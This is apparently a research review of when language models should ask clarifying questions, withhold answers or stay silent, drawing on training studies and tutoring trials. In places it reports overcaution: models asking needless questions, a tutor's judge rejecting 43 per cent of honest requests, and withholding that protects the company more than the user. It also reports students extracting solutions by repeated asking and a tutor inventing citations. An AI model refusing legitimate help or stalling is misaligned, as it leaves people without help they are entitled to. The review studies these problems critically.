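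People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted more of them unchanged:

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 46% | 60% |
| Correct ones accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty ones accepted | 39% | 52% |

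Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. Users who were asked questions got recommendations based on their stated preferences. The other group's recommendations were based on preferences picked at random, so those users had more reason to ask for changes. People reported the planted mistakes 30 per cent of the time with questions and 38 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

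The clearest warning comes from within the group that answered questions. When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, they accepted 60 per cent of recommendations and pointed out the mistake in 23 per cent of cases. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43 per cent and pointed it out in 37 per cent. Random preferences may again explain part of the difference in acceptance, because the part without a question didn't reflect the user's wishes, but these preferences are less likely to explain why people missed a two-week delivery time.

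The formula for asking assumes that the user's reply leads to a correct answer. If the model can still make a mistake afterwards, the question may make the user less likely to catch it, which makes asking less worthwhile. So after asking whether someone will fit a lock themselves, a model should recheck the one-week deadline and state the delivery date next to the deadline in its recommendation.

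## How are models trained to ask useful questions?

Most methods reward a question for what happens after the user replies, instead of comparing it with a finished answer. Real people can't continue every training conversation, so another model usually plays the user. Models trained this way often get better results, sometimes with real people too. But they can also learn to ask questions when they already have the information they need. A simulated user who always answers patiently and clearly also makes questions look more useful than they are.

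### Why comparing single replies punishes questions

In ordinary preference training, a judge compares a finished answer with a question without seeing the better answer the model might have written after hearing from the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why judges favour complete answers that assume one meaning. That explanation would also fit Shaikh and colleagues' finding that rejected replies in preference data contained questions more often than preferred ones.

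*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a finished function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. In the other reply, the model asks how the user wants the function to work.

One reply to a coding request was a finished function, and the other was a question to the user. A judge of helpfulness preferred the function. A test of the code gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. When the score also covered the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to code that passed every test.

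### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues build this foresight into the training data. Take the request "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film. Each acceptable answer stands for one simulated user, so one user expects Aileen Quinn (1982), another Alicia Morton (1999) and a third Quvenzhané Wallis (2014). The request then becomes a training example in five steps:

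1. The model writes several possible replies, including the answer "Aileen Quinn" and the question "Which film do you mean?"
2. A second model plays each of the three users and answers the question.
3. The system answers each user. Suppose it gets the 1982 and 2014 films right and the 1999 one wrong.
4. Each of the original replies scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. "Aileen Quinn" scores 1/3 and the question scores 2/3.
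5. Direct preference optimization makes the question more likely and the direct answer less likely.

If the system could answer correctly for only one film, the question and the direct answer would both score 1/3. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The model therefore learns to ask based on whether it can use the reply, as well as whether the request is ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on questions from Natural Questions and AmbigQA, then tested them on 1,960 other questions. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many of the expected answers a system found with how many of its answers were right.

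| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, questions chosen by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions chosen by the answers they led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, yet it was worse at picking useful questions.

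Asking helped even when the question had only one answer. On those questions, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it always asked and 25.4 when it always answered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a clarifying question can help a model find the right answer even to a clear request. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knew the expected answer and gave hints in its replies, although the researchers threw out any that contained the answer itself.

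The systems that decided when to ask a question did so about 60 per cent of the time. Llama 2's decisions agreed with human labels of ambiguity in 53.7 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 52.1 per cent from asking at random equally often. It was somewhat better at identifying clear questions that it could answer correctly, with 61.9 per cent, against 55.4 per cent for random asking.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

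CollabLLM looks further ahead. After each reply, GPT-4o mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is an average over such continuations of

task success − length cost + interactivity.

The length penalty rises with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, programming and maths, and compared it with the original model and with one that they had instructed to ask questions:

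| Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the instructed model. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2 and 4 points. Interactivity improved by 46.3 per cent, but training rewarded interactivity directly, so the task results are better evidence that the questions were useful.

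Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 real users, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. They spent 15.6 per cent less time than with the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. However, everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the experiment can't show how CollabLLM would suit someone who only wanted a quick draft.

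CollabLLM also asked too many questions. One participant complained of having to repeat information. In a separate test on questions about a text, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but also on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

Whether CollabLLM's extra questions are an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If 10 out of 100 are, CollabLLM would ask questions in response to roughly four more of those 10 than the original model, and roughly 16 more of the 90 clear ones. Wu and colleagues give ambiguous and clear requests equal weight in their average, which makes CollabLLM look better than it would if most requests were clear.

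### Learning from the most informative conversations

An earlier method rewarded questions for making a good final answer more probable. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) paired everyday requests with invented people to make 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 wrote an ideal reply for each combination, using both the request and the person's description. For a vegetarian who wanted a pasta recipe, the ideal reply would contain no meat.

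The model in training, Mistral 7B, was given only the request. For each combination of request and person, it held ten conversations with another model playing the person. The researchers kept the conversation that most raised the probability the original Mistral gave to the ideal reply, and trained the model on its questions from that conversation. For example, asking about diet would make a vegetarian recipe more probable, but asking about the user's favourite colour probably wouldn't.

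After the model had two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose its final replies over the original model's 72 per cent of the time. When different models simulated the users, the best results were 65 and 62 per cent, so part of the gain depended on the simulated user the model had trained with.

Training the model on the questions alone made it lose the ability to answer, so it kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final replies. When they used GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model learned to make things up, because those replies used facts about the person that had never come up in the conversation.

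STaR-GATE could teach a model which questions to ask but not whether to ask any, because it compared conversations only with one another and never with an immediate answer, and because the researchers set the number of turns at random.

### Separating the decision from the wording

If one model both decides whether to ask and writes the question, correcting a bad decision also changes how it writes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) avoids this with a method called BACE. At each turn, a model with fixed weights drafts one question and one answer. A small add-on estimates the reward each draft would lead to and sends the one with the higher estimate. Reinforcement learning trains only the add-on.

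The task comes from shopping conversations in which the assistant has to work out which item the customer means. A right answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The assistant can ask up to three questions. In one conversation, a customer asks about a grey jacket, which could be any of eight items. The assistant can't see colours, so it has to ask about other features.

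BACE asked about the brand, which narrowed the options to five items. It then asked whether the jacket was on the left or the right, which narrowed them to two, and whether it was at the top or the bottom, which narrowed them to one. It answered correctly and scored 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Two rival methods stopped after the second question and guessed wrong, so each scored −1.2. With two items remaining, guessing adds 0 to the score on average, while asking one more question and then answering correctly adds 0.9.

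Khebour and Krishnaswamy used about 11,000 conversations for training and 2,483 for testing. All the trained versions started from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to imitate an ideal questioner. This questioner was a program that was given the item the customer wanted and always asked the question that narrowed the list most. GRPO then trained the whole model on complete conversations, while ArCHer, an older method, scored each turn separately. The last two columns give the share of conversations in which the model found the right item with exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner.

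| Method | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 2% | 2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 62% | 20% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

GRPO gives every question in a conversation the same credit, whether it is useful or redundant. BACE avoided the damage that the other two methods did, but it improved on imitation training by only 0.002. The last column is based on only 48 conversations. BACE helped more when the imitation training used fewer examples, raising the reward from 0.908 to 0.945.

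Counting question marks can mislead, as the untrained model's results show. By the researchers' count, the model asked a question in 52 per cent of the conversations that needed none and asked none in 74 per cent of those that needed one. But most of its questions were offers, such as asking whether to add the item to the customer's basket. In a smaller set of conversations, only 6 of its 368 opening questions asked which item the customer meant.

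The task also made it unusually easy to decide whether to ask, because the list of possible items contained only one when a request was clear. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that over 99 per cent of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained. A programmer could write that rule in one line. In most conversations nobody supplies a list of everything the user might mean, and BACE hasn't been tested in that harder setting.

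### Practising with a limited number of questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to choose among many possible questions. If a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast, the model could ask about the food, the people or the wood of the table. The table matters most if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

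The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed one to 15 details from each. The model saw the shortened description, questioned a simulated user who knew the full one, and wrote a new description. Its reward was the share of the missing details that the new description contained, so recovering six out of eight earned 0.75. The model asked as many questions as there were missing details, so wasting one usually left a detail out of the new description.

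Training on only 290 descriptions raised the share of missing details that Qwen3-8B recovered on new descriptions from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When the model couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds in a preregistered study. Each person tried to recreate a photograph by describing it to an assistant and answering its questions. They could stop at any point before the limit of 15 questions.

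| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity gain nearly doubled, although both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1. Among rounds with the same number of answers, the trained model also used about 1,420 fewer tokens per round. Its reasoning shrank by about 1,550 tokens, while the text users saw grew by about 130.

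People answered fewer questions but had more to read and write. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and the answers were about 17 words longer. The reward didn't penalize extra words, so the model had an incentive to get more out of each question. A developer who wants to save users effort should measure how much they read and type as well as how many questions they answer.

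The model didn't learn when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask a simulated user, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details on average. It had never practised this choice because the number of questions was always fixed in training.

The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, which should have taught it to ask the most important questions first. But when tested with impatient users, it recovered fewer of the details than the version trained with patient users (65.9 per cent compared with 69.1 per cent).

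### Using disagreement between models

In CLAIM, Yang and colleagues measure how much five models disagree about a request. A program groups answers with similar meanings. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the uncertainty is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.50 when one disagrees and about 1.05 when they split two, two and one. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for asking at 0.45, so a single dissenting model is enough to exceed it. The result conflicted with their separate check for missing information on 52 per cent of the training requests.

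To choose a question, CLAIM writes three candidates, simulates the user's answer to each and has the five models respond again with that answer. Suppose their first responses to a request for coffee shops split two, two and one. If all five responses match once the user names the city, the question about the city reduces the uncertainty by 1.05. If the responses split three, one and one once the user says what coffee they like, that question reduces it by only about 0.10. CLAIM keeps the question about the city as a training example.

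This process can take 25 model calls per request, but only while preparing the data. Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The reward depended on the output's plausibility, its format, and how well it matched the decision in the training data.

They compared the result with ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples. The table shows how often each model was right about whether to ask:

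| Test | Requests that need a question | Original Llama | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | 61.9% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM performed about as well as ClariLM using a twelfth of the data. On IN3, however, a model that always asked a question would be right 88 per cent of the time, slightly more often than CLAIM. The other two tests contain more clear requests, so they are better evidence that a model can judge when to ask.

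On ClariLM's test, an imitation-trained version asked about the right missing detail 55 per cent of the time when the questions in its training data were chosen by how much they reduced uncertainty, compared with 43 per cent when they were chosen without this measure.

But five models can agree on a wrong answer, and CLAIM would count that as a reduction in uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the final answer against what the user expected, which requires data that list the expected answers.

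### The trouble with simulated users

A model playing a user tends to be more helpful than a real user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played a customer, compared with 15.3 per cent of real customers' messages. The simulated customers were also uniformly polite, while real ones were more likely to complain that something was ridiculous.

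This can make a question look more valuable than it is. In the example about Annie, the question satisfied two of the three simulated users because all of them replied. If half of the real users gave up instead of replying, the question would satisfy only one third of them, the same share as the direct answer, and the tie would go to the direct answer.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a user. Another was trained on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT models. In tests with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51 per cent of the time, which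 is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58 per cent of the time.

A larger role-player didn't help much. On a test built from real conversations, an assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter role-player beat the untrained one 60 per cent of the time. Using a 32-billion-parameter role-player raised that to 63 per cent. With simulated users that had learned from real messages, a similar increase in size raised the figure from 68 to 75 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-players are too predictable, so the assistant never practises with people who skip steps, rephrase things confusingly or get annoyed.

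Their reward covered the quality of whole conversations, so the result isn't specifically about clarifying questions. It also seems to conflict with the results for CollabLLM and the image assistant, which were both trained with simulated users and still did better with real people. The task may explain part of the difference. People recreating a photograph could look at it and give a definite answer, much like the simulated user. Suh and colleagues found the largest differences between their simulated users in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no significant difference in maths or programming.

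User simulators trained on real messages still have flaws. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that UserLM-8b, one such simulator, supplied 4.8 codes and other identifiers per message, while people supplied 2.6. An assistant that practises with such a simulator gets details that a real customer would have left out.

Simulated users also need a realistic reason to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues set their simulated users' patience at random, but real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and suggest basing simulated patience on how much useful information is still missing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead trains the simulated user to reply and to rate the assistant at every turn. These ratings could show that a question annoyed the user even when they answered it.

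## When is it right to withhold an answer the model could give?

A model should withhold an answer when the user will later have to do the same work alone and has agreed to learn it. The best evidence comes from a school trial in which students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than students with only books and notes. Students who got hints avoided that loss but did no better than the books-and-notes group. The case for withholding advice on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, is much weaker.

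### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 maths tutors involving nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with only books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot as well, or with a tutor instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

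These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

| | Books and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The hint tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no detectable effect on exam scores, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 9 per cent to a gain of about 7 per cent.

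In one practice problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. When a student asked for the answer, the ordinary chatbot would usually solve the problem. The hint tutor first asked students to show their work. If they hadn't started, it was instructed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. It would still tell students whether their own answer was right.

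The ordinary chatbot could have harmed students by teaching them its mistakes or by letting them copy. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. Students also lost about as many practice marks to its arithmetic errors as to its reasoning errors, although students following the steps should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Most students were probably copying, and their most common message was a request for the answer.

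The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the hint tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Those must explain part of its large lead during practice. A cleaner test would give both tutors the same solutions and notes, and tell only one of them to withhold answers. The exam also came straight after practice, so the results don't show what students remembered a month later.

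Students were poor judges of their own learning and exam performance. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the hint tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

### Hints in British classrooms

A tutor can also hold back too long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice maths questions. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM. LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would help pupils find their own mistake, and a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it.

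| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question on the topic, including the second try | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat written hints by 26 percentage points on the second try, but by less than 5 on the next topic. Most of the apparent learning right after a tutoring session evidently doesn't carry over to the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

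No group was just given the answer, so this trial can't show whether withholding it helped. It provides more evidence on how long to withhold an answer. The human tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44 per cent of those changes, or about one in nine of all its messages, adjusted the pace so that pupils wouldn't get exasperated. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave when LearnLM asked yet another question about how they had found it. Without the tutors, LearnLM would have kept asking questions after some pupils had lost patience, so the good results are due to both LearnLM and its supervisors.

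### A trial at 19 universities

The largest trial has the most encouraging result but is the least informative about withholding. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools for 55 classes with 7,200 students in all. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term, then compared changes in scores on exams that students sat without AI.

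Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The plausible range runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Satisfaction in course evaluations fell by 0.11 standard deviations, but this could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a modest fall to a slight rise.

The instructors built 33 types of tool, and the average class used AI for three different teaching purposes. Some classes had coaches that answered questions with questions, while others had practice exams, role-play with simulated clients or a guide to the course materials. Li and colleagues say the trial was too small to tell which worked. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which is consistent with the Turkish result but doesn't test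 it. When students described what they valued, 49 per cent mentioned practice and exam preparation, and only 2 per cent mentioned support for critical thinking, the category that included praise for hints.

### When a full answer teaches

Unrestricted help can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about a new topic with or without off-the-shelf AI, which had no instructions to hold back. Access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there on a second unaided test a week later.

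The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the Turkish trial. The undergraduates wrote an essay about an unfamiliar subject, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. The test measured their knowledge of the subject, so the AI took over work that wasn't tested, whereas the chatbot in Turkey took over exactly the work that the exam covered.

Full solutions can teach mathematics too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who got help written by ChatGPT, apparently as worked solutions, improved by 17 per cent, while those with no help improved by less than 2 per cent. A worked solution helps someone who studies it and then tries the next problem, but not someone who just copies the last line.

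*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports both harms named in its title. It contrasts AI systems with a mentor, who cares more about the other person's growth than about immediate results. But unlike a mentor, a chat model often lacks information about what the person is trying to become good at.

When deciding whether to give a hint instead of the answer, a model could compare the extra effort of the hint with the benefit of being able to do the task alone, multiplied by the chance that the user will ever have to. If a hint takes a pupil ten extra minutes and saves an hour of revision for an exam that will certainly take place, the hint is worth giving. An accountant who needs a spreadsheet formula today may have a 5 per cent chance of ever having to write one unaided. The expected saving is then three minutes, less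 than the ten the hint takes, so the model should give the formula.

### Building a tutor that holds back

Telling a model to give only hints is easy, but it may give in when a frustrated student keeps asking. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university programming courses in which the model doesn't decide how much help to give. The design has eight levels of help:

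0. Encourage the student without adding anything new.
1. Restate the problem.
2. Point to the relevant concept or slide.
3. Ask a leading question about the next step.
4. Describe the approach in words, without code.
5. Work through a different problem.
6. Outline the code and leave the key lines blank.
7. Show the full solution.

Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest level of help the tutor may give. The program uses records such as which topics the student has mastered. It never receives the student's message, so students can't change the limit by pleading. Students who have mastered less can get more help, but only the instructor can unlock level 7.

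The model then writes a reply within the limit, and another program strips out solution code. When the risk of a leak is high, a second model checks the draft and can send it back for revision. The second model sees the draft, the limit and the course materials, but not the student's message, which might contain a trick.

Pisan counts too much withholding as a failure, because a student who gets too little help will go back to an ordinary chatbot. In the first full test, the judge sent back 43 per cent of the replies to honest requests for help with code. One cause was that the limit on help for strong students was too low for the tutor to help them with a bug in their own program. Pisan raised the limit to at least level 4 for students who showed their code and asked for help with it.

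As Pisan fixed the leaks, subtler ones appeared. At first the model gave away fragments of code. Later it stopped writing code but told a student exactly which comparison sign was wrong, leaving the student nothing to work out. Pisan also found that an instruction to base every statement on course materials had led the model to invent citations when it had no relevant material.

In the final test, every reply stayed within its limit and the judge sent back none of the replies to honest requests. But each test used only about two dozen scripted messages, and Pisan kept changing the system until it passed. Even if 24 fresh messages produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 12 per cent. No students took part, so the results don't show whether anyone learns more from this tutor.

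The program that strips out code is known to miss solutions written in plain prose, in another programming language or in several separate pieces, so the judge has to catch those. A determined student can still paste the problem into another chatbot. Pisan accepts this and aims only to make the tutor the easiest place to get help.

### How answers leak out

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a GPT-4o tutor that relied only on its instructions, which were to ask probing questions and avoid direct answers. Over one semester, 309 students in a cybersecurity course sent it more than 142,000 messages while they tried to break into practice systems. The tutor had no access to the solutions, so it could only give away what it had worked out itself.

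The researchers read the tutor's last reply in a sample of 379 conversations. The tutor gave the solution in 14.5 per cent of them, told the student what to do next in 46 per cent, and explained an idea or broke the problem into steps in 27 per cent. It asked a probing question in only 2 per cent, although last replies may undercount these because a conversation is less likely to end on a question.

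The true leak rate could be higher or lower than 14.5 per cent. Tompkins and colleagues point out that students who get a solution tend to stop there, so solutions are overrepresented among the last replies. But looking only at last replies can miss solutions the tutor gave away earlier. The sample also came from popular, straightforward challenges, where a leak is easiest to recognize.

Students sometimes got a solution by persisting. One asked for the commands six times, with small variations, until the tutor supplied enough for a solution. Such requests made up only 3.5 per cent of all messages, but the tutor gave the solution in 5 of the 11 sampled conversations that ended with one.

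Fifty-seven per cent of the students surveyed stopped using the tutor or used it less as the semester went on. The most common reason was that it was bad at the harder challenges. Others complained that it repeated itself, and one student switched to a stronger ChatGPT model. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that banning the tutor from solving problems was partly responsible. On a routine task, a tutor can hint at the next step of a known procedure. An open-ended task may have no such procedure, so the hints become generic, and anything more specific may give the answer away. GPT-4o's limits presumably contributed too, and a stronger model might find better hints.

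### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) extends withholding beyond homework, announcing new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI says, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer. It should ask questions, weigh the pros and cons and help the user think it through.

Unlike a maths tutor, who knows the dimensions of the garden in the algebra problem, a model asked about a relationship has only one person's account, perhaps written after an argument. The right choice also depends on what that person wants from life, so the model often has no answer to withhold. In that case, it would be more honest to say that it can't tell from one side of the story, and to ask about whatever would make a difference.

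Sometimes, though, the user has said enough for the model to answer directly. If someone writes that their boyfriend hits them and has threatened to do worse if they leave, the model should say that they are in danger and help them find a safe way to leave. Giving them a balanced list of pros and cons would be evasive.

There are good reasons for caution in ordinary cases. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. If a user lists a boyfriend's faults, an agreeable model will probably recommend leaving, and the user may mistake this for an independent opinion. And if a million people asked, a slight bias in the model that led one in a hundred to leave would end 10,000 relationships.

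A model that withholds its conclusion can still influence the user through the questions it asks, and the user may find that influence harder to notice. Asking "When did you last feel happy with him?" pushes the user in a different direction from asking "What would you miss?"

### Protecting the user or the company

A company has its own reasons to have its model withhold an answer. A screenshot of ChatGPT telling someone to leave their husband could embarrass OpenAI, and bad medical, legal or financial advice could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledges this general motive at the start of its 2025 Model Spec, where one of the three goals listed is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

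Serving the user and protecting the developer can both lead to the same reply, so the best evidence of the motive is what the model leaves out. In a medical example from OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, ChatGPT explains a user's lab results and helps them prepare questions for their doctor. This serves the user, because they get the information and the doctor can add an examination and a medical history that the model doesn't have. If ChatGPT had only told the user to consult a doctor, it would have protected OpenAI at least as well, but the user wouldn't have understood their results any better.

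The same test applies to legal and financial questions. A tenant with an eviction notice needs to know that there may be a deadline for responding and that missing it could lose them the case. A model that recommends a lawyer without mentioning deadlines protects the company but leaves the tenant at risk, especially if they can't afford a lawyer. If someone asks whether to put their savings into one company's shares, the model can clearly explain the risk, even if it won't tell them what to buy.

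The two motives are hard to separate in the break-up question, because OpenAI's reply helps the user and also ensures that nobody can quote ChatGPT as telling someone to break up. To check, one can imagine that the company could never be blamed for the answer. Asking about the other side of the story would still make sense, but refusing to give any opinion after an hour of conversation, to a user who has asked three times, would be harder to justify.

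### Paternalism

Paternalism means limiting someone's choices for their own good. A model can be accused of this when it could answer an adult's question, but it or its developer decides that the adult is better off without the answer. A good friend might ask a few questions first, but would eventually say what they thought.

One reply is that the user consented. This is convincing when someone opens a tutoring application or tells the model at the start of term to give only hints. They may be annoyed the night before a deadline, but they could have foreseen that when they chose the arrangement. It is less convincing for the students in Turkey, whose classes were randomly assigned a tutor and who never saw its instructions. Schools routinely make such decisions for pupils, and most people accept that. But an adult who asks ChatGPT about their boyfriend has neither agreed to such an arrangement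 nor joined a school that could choose it for them.

Giving the reason for withholding an answer also helps, and takes one sentence. A tutor can say that it is giving a hint because the pupil won't have a chatbot in the exam, and a pupil who has no exam can then say so. The reason has to be true. A model that says "only you can know" when it has formed a view is concealing that view.

Giving the answer on request is the strongest protection against paternalism, but it has a drawback in tutoring. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey gave answers on request, and most students asked for them. A compromise is to make the answer available after a real attempt, as most of the instructors in the university trial did. The student can still get the answer, though it takes longer.

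Giving an answer does much less harm when the question is about a personal decision, because the user isn't practising for an exam. OpenAI prefers guidelines to fixed rules partly to avoid paternalism, and by that reasoning the break-up example should be a guideline rather than a root-level rule. The model would then ask questions first, but answer if the user insists.

The model can also make its advice conditional. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models lean towards the form "if X is what you value then do Y". For example, a model could tell a user that she should probably leave her boyfriend if she wants children and he is certain that he doesn't. She gets a definite opinion and can see which of her own wishes it depends on.

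OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether people decide better with questions than with an opinion. The tutoring trials can't settle this, because a decision about a break-up has no right answer, unlike an exam question. To test it fairly, researchers could randomly assign willing users to get either questions alone or questions followed by an opinion, then ask them six months later what they had done and whether they regretted it. The researchers would also have to count the people who gave up on the questions and asked another chatbot.

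## When should a model stay silent?

A tutor that withholds an answer still sends a hint. In an ordinary chat, a model can't stay silent, because the software requests a reply after every message. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi et al., 2026) points out that models are also trained as if a reply were always wanted. Even a row of smileys gets a reply, often a long one. This does little harm when one person is talking to one model and waiting for its answer.

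In a group chat, a spoken conversation or a long piece of work that it is watching, a model should speak only if the help is worth more than the interruption and no better moment is likely to come. Current models are especially bad at judging whether to wait. (Ending an abusive conversation also leaves the user without a reply, but its purpose is to stop the abuse.)

### How a model can choose to say nothing

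The simplest method gives the model an output that means "no reply". In *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama 3 8B follows a group discussion and starts writing a reply after every message. If its first token is ">", the software stops it and shows nothing. Otherwise the model finishes its reply.

Another method uses a separate small model to decide when to speak, and calls the chat model only then. Patel and colleagues compared the two methods on turns where silence was right. The single model stayed silent on 96.6 per cent of them, the small model on 93.2 per cent, and Llama without special training on 81.7 per cent. The small model took 6 milliseconds per message instead of 30 and used about a thirtieth of the memory, which matters for an assistant that has to check every message in a busy chat. But the test didn't also measure how often the models stayed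 silent when they should have helped, so a system that never spoke would have scored 100 per cent.

A third method scores the value of interrupting. *PRISM* (2026) compares the expected cost of a false alarm with the expected cost of missed help. Let p be the chance that the user would accept the help and n the chance that they need it. If a false alarm costs F and missed help costs M, the assistant should speak when

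(1 − p) × F < p × n × M,

which means when

p > F / (F + nM).

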